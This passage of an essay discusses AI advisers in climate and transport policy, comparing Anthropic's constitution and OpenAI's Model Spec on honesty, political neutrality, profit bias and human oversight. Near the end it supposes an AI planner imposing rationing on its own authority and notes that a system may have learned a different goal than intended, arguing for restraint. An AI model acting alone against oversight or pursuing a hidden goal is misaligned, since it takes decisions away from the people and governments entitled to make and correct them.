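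When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In Stockholm, by contrast, support kept growing for years after the charge began, which suggests that living with a policy changes minds more durably than a conversation about it. Still, a shift that lasts only a week can win a referendum. The participants had volunteered for a paid study, though, and most voters would not spend 14 minutes discussing road charges with an AI.

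An AI company might also have its own political interests. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidising AI technology. An AI planner that often mentioned how much carbon AI can save would therefore benefit its owner politically, even if its claims were true.

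### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Developers have published rules that bear on these questions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company tries to train into its models. OpenAI revises its counterpart, the Model Spec, fairly often, so the comparison below uses the December 2025 version.

Both documents call for the model to tell people things they may not want to hear. Under the constitution, Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". If Claude objects to a task, it can raise its concern, suggest an alternative, ask for authorisation or decline to take part, and it may refuse even Anthropic. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's models should not flatter users and should point out when a request seems to conflict with what the user is trying to achieve.

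On disputed political questions, Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a professional who deals with the public, giving balanced information and usually not volunteering opinions. OpenAI's Model Spec asks for an objective point of view and forbids steering users towards an agenda. An official who asks either company's model how to halve emissions should therefore hear about rationing and the case against it, but neither model should campaign for rationing. Such an answer would already be better than the cautious lists that chatbots have tended to give.

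Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec also address profit bias. Under the constitution, Anthropic's interests get no special weight in Claude's advice, and Anthropic doesn't want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake. The Model Spec doesn't allow the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. Both documents are less strict about the businesses that deploy the models, which can, for instance, limit the subjects a model will discuss.

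Both documents say that the model may express concern about a choice that mainly affects the person making it, but should respect that person's decision. A woman who has heard about the emissions and still wants to fly to Canada should get help finding a flight. A city's transport plan affects people who aren't in the conversation, so the limits on acting alone matter more. The constitution gives very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. It tells Claude to prefer cautious actions and, for now, to more or less rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. The Model Spec similarly says that the model must not appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality, and that an agent should stay within the scope its users have agreed to.

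Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec differ most on where the model's aims should come from. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own, partly in case human oversight fails, and to be committed to oversight in case those values turn out badly. The Model Spec relies more on instructions, and says the model should not try to benefit humanity directly unless told to. An AI planner that followed the constitution might well decide that a city should cut its car use, but it would have to argue for this openly and accept the answer. The Model Spec would give it much less room to form that opinion.

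These describe what the companies want, but the experiments on conflicts between instructions and trained values showed that models don't reliably do what their developers intend.

### Could restraint block a change that people need?

Someone who thinks the climate is an emergency may find this restraint irresponsible. If the system understands the problem better than any government, each year that ministers ignore its recommendations does irreversible damage. Stockholm's congestion charge strengthens the objection. Only 34% of residents supported it shortly before it began, and politicians broke a promise by introducing it. Residents later came to like the charge, but it might never have existed if politicians had waited for majority support.

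Anthropic accepts part of this. It acknowledges in its constitution that a model that never acts against human oversight will also hold back when acting would have been right, and that the loss may not be small. The company accepts that loss because people can't yet understand and verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to identify those cases.

This seems to me to be the right place to rest the argument, with one correction to the Stockholm comparison.

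Politicians forced the charge through in Stockholm, and voters could see what they had done and punish them for it. That September, voters did elect a liberal and conservative majority in the city, which then reintroduced the charge because the parties had promised to follow the referendum. A restrained AI doesn't prevent any of that. If the planner recommends rationing, a government brave enough to try it can do so at once.

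An AI that imposed rationing would not have to stand for election. People also could not check its judgement by looking at its plan, because an AI whose goal is to cut emissions and one that has only learned to cut car journeys may recommend the same road closures.

Traffic forecasts are easy to check within weeks, so a city could reasonably give more freedom to a system that had been right about traffic fifty times. The city would learn much less from that record about whether to trust the system to weigh a grandmother's hospital visits against the climate in 2100, because no measurement will show whether it got that right. Anthropic presents its restrictions on Claude as suited to the present period and expects to give it more autonomy as trust grows. Until there are better ways to check a system's goals, people will lose out when a government turns down good advice that would have helped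 them. A government can reduce that loss by running more trials of reversible measures.
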